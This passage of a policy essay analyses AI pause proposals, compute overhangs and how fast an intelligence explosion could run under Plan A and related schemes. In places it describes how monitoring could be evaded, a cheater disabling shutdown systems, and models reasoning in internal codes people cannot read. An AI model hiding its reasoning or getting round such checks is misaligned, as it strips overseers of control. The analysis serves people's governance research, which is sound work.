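MIRI adds that Altman used the overhang as a reason to hurry in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware. This does little by itself to refute the argument, which could be right even if Altman had an interest in making it, but it points to a real flaw. Racing uses up an overhang only if the chip supply stays roughly fixed, and racing persuades investors to pay for more chips. Even during the chip shortage of 2026, companies were building data centres for runs many times larger than any known one.

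MIRI's reply is less convincing about learning from experience. MIRI argues that exposing people to smarter and smarter AI as fast as possible is a poor way to develop the necessary engineering discipline. Belrose would answer that researchers can't study problems in models that don't exist yet. Stein-Perlman's question seems the most useful: is it better to have two years of progress spread over two years, or no progress for two years and then two years' worth at once? Anyone who thinks safety research depends on access to strong models will prefer steady progress, but that preference supports a slow, even pace and doesn't justify going as fast as possible.

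### Plan A and its "dry tinder"

The overhang became a practical question again in the summer of 2026, when AI Futures Project followed its scenario *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding the disaster described in the first scenario. In its detailed story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this plan, called Plan A, developers publish all their AI research, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and the two governments can destroy each other's data centres if either cheats.

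Plan A holds back software but lets the stock of chips grow, on the view that larger models built with well-understood methods are easier to control. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson criticizes this choice by comparing it to a city that keeps a fire outside its gates while filling its streets with wooden structures for studying it. If anyone lets the fire in, it will spread much faster than before.

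Davidson's calculation uses Plan A's own figures. The world's stock of AI compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total, and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With $k$ times the compute, the speed-up is therefore

$$S = 5^{\log_{10} k} \approx k^{0.7}$$

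which gives 25 for $k = 100$ and 625 for $k = 10{,}000$. Davidson rounds the second figure to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These numbers depend heavily on extrapolating far beyond anything observed. Gan's model of the AI race, for example, assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected instead that if a researcher has to wait a week for an experiment's result, extra chips don't shorten the wait. If a tenth of the year's work can't be sped up and the rest goes $S$ times faster, the explosion takes $0.1 + 0.9/S$ years, which is more than a tenth of a year however large $S$ is. The table compares these assumptions.

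| Assumption | Length in 2033, with 100 times the compute | Length in 2040, with 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Five times faster for each tenfold increase | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Speed rises with the square root of compute | 37 days | 4 days |
| Five times faster for each tenfold increase, but a tenth of the work can't speed up | 50 days | 37 days |

The objection about waiting removes most of the difference between 2033 and 2040. It doesn't make Plan A work, because 37 days is still about a tenth of a year.

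Speed matters because other countries take time to respond. Suppose they need two weeks to notice that someone has cheated and to act. By then, the cheater has used 4% of the time it needs if the explosion takes a year, but is nearly finished if it takes 15 days. Davidson thinks a single secret project could gain a decisive strategic advantage within a week, and that anyone who feared this would be tempted to go first. The treasure argument is most plausible when the explosion is this fast, because a follower that starts two weeks late might never get the chance to catch up.

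Unused algorithms accumulate during a pause, as chips do. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A cheater could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. The number of countries and companies able to cheat also grows as more of them reach the frontier.

How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. If an uncontrolled explosion in 2030 is 99% likely to kill everyone, making a later one 100 times faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion in 2030, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

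### The reply to Davidson

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before publishing because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the project's main answer as mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would work only while China kept sending them encrypted permission. China would put its data centres in Canada under the same conditions. A country that started a secret intelligence explosion would lose its chips before it could finish. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones.

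Davidson sees three ways this threat could fail. Inspectors may be too slow, especially if the cheater has millions of AI workers looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The cheater may defend its data centres or disable the shutdown system. Davidson worries most about the third, that the other country may decide not to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking the other, whereas Plan A depends on the victim being willing to attack at once, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return.

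By 2040, destroying compute on both sides could be an unattractive option for China. Under Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by then and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in protected storage, where the split is still the 80% to 8% that existed before the deal. If both sides destroyed everything outside storage, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. A Chinese government that caught the Americans cheating might well prefer to race. Davidson's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval.

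Davidson tentatively prefers to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave much less spare compute for a cheater to use. Governments could also reverse the decision, since they can build more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies depend on. However, software leaks more easily to secret projects, and new methods may be harder to control. One promising but worrying method is to have a model reason in internal codes people can't read.

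Readers also objected to this. One told Forethought that progress in software is much less predictable, because somebody might discover a new kind of AI that needs little data. The same reader added that governments would find it harder to decide which research to allow than to count chips. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, another reader preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and thought these alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that this variant was among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

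Davidson makes the stronger argument about cheating. Mutually assured destruction might work, but it requires two governments to remain willing for a decade to wreck their own economies within hours. With fewer spare chips, they would have longer to react and less to destroy. Neither Davidson nor the AI Futures Project seems sure whether that would justify slower progress on safe methods.

### Moving compute instead of leaving it idle

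Plan A requires a treaty, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, has since had doubts about waiting for one. He told Lawfare's podcast in August that serious American regulation should probably have come first in the story, since it would make a deal with China more likely. Two other authors, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, followed in November with a proposal that companies could start using almost immediately.

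Larsen and Dean want AI companies to move compute away from capability research and towards serving customers and safety. Each company would log everything its chips did and sort the work by whether it could improve the company's models. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for safety research and for detecting misuse each rise from 4% to 11%.

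They expect a 15% cap starting in January 2027 to cause a year's delay. They don't think that is long enough, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A.

A simple calculation also suggests a delay of about that length. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, its research compute is back to the original amount after

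$$\frac{\ln 4.3}{\ln 4} \approx 1.05 \text{ years}$$

A cap set as a percentage of a growing stock of chips therefore delays the growth of research compute without stopping it. Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the number of chips.

A cheater would gain much less under this proposal than under Plan A. A company that went from the 15% cap back to 64% would have 4.3 times as much research compute. Its research would go 2.8 times as fast by the AI Futures Project's rule and 2.1 times as fast by Gan's. In Plan A, the corresponding figure for 2033 is 25. The company would also have to take chips away from paying customers, who would notice. Because the chips earn money under this kind of limit, a company has less reason to resent the rule and would lose more by breaking it.

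Much depends on how well audits catch cheating. A company could disguise capability research as safety work, or pay an outside firm to generate training data for it. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% limit might be using 21%. By Gan's rule, this would make its research 18% faster, which is an advantage but not a decisive one.

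An earlier proposal by Lifland and colleagues partly avoids the difficulty of distinguishing safety research from capability research. It would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they must publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the published share for capability research would be paying for research that benefits its competitors. Rivals' ability to copy a method, which weakens the treasure argument, would therefore help enforce the rule.

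Lifland and colleagues also describe a stricter temporary pause, in which companies use all their compute for customers. Even then, they note, a company could prepare training data to use later, and its staff could find ways to run models more cheaply. So some progress would build up during the pause. The think tank IFP would have companies move resources out of automated AI research only if that research passed a threshold for severe risk. Companies could then use those resources to spread existing AI more widely.

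### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for capability research, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports these medians from the AI Futures Project's modelling of the effects. The last two rows assume that companies keep the waiting period throughout the takeoff.

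| Measure | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

A delay of two or three days is only 5% to 7% of a six-week pause. In terms of Stein-Perlman's models, the forecasters expect progress to jump almost all the way back to the old curve, with $\theta$ around 0.94. That makes sense if researchers keep working and only the big run is delayed, but the same figure shouldn't be applied to a pause that also stops research. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

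The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so a company can't make up for it with one large run. It also interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. A company that cheated would get help from its newest model a few weeks or months early, which could matter a great deal late in a takeoff. It would matter less now, since AI is only roughly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic.

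The postponement is a useful precedent even if it achieves little directly. Anthropic had been only eight days ahead of OpenAI that month, so the treasure argument implies that waiting six weeks was too risky. Anthropic evidently disagreed, perhaps because a developer loses little by waiting another six weeks if it recovers most of the progress afterwards. The AI Futures Project would like Anthropic to go much further. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to reach an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

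### Designing a pause that people will keep

The number of spare chips is the most important thing for such an agreement to limit. If large training runs are paused for two years but companies may keep buying chips, and compute grows fivefold a year, a cheater at the end can use 25 times as much compute as the last legal run. By the AI Futures Project's rule, that makes an intelligence explosion about 9.5 times faster. If the agreement also fixes spending on chips, so that compute grows only 1.3-fold a year, the cheater has 1.7 times as much compute and an explosion is 1.4 times faster. Plan A restrains chips somewhat. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the scenario describes tradable compute permits that hold growth to one doubling a year, but after ten years the total would still be about 1,000 times larger.

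Chips are easier to track than ideas, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure compute by the machines' speed, memory and connections, and that few companies have much of it. Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing, so a training limit also needs records of the kind Larsen and Dean propose. The two measures complement each other. Inspectors who take two weeks to find a violation are useless against an intelligence explosion that lasts one week, but quite effective against one that lasts a year.

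How a pause ends also affects the reward for restarting. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a limit could end suddenly: it may expire, a court may strike it down, or a government may panic about a foreign rival. Companies that expected this would keep their chips and training plans ready. They would have less reason to do so if the limit rose gradually. Suppose that after the two-year pause, governments let the largest permitted run grow tenfold a year. A company that got a month ahead of the schedule would have about 1.2 times as much compute as rivals that followed it. If the limit disappeared all at once, a company that restarted a month early would have 25 times as much. Under the gradual schedule, training runs would take between four and five years to catch up with the size they would have reached without a pause.

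A gradual schedule does little to deter a secret project that would ignore every limit. Such a project needs many chips and enough time before anyone notices, and governments can reduce both only while the pause is in force.
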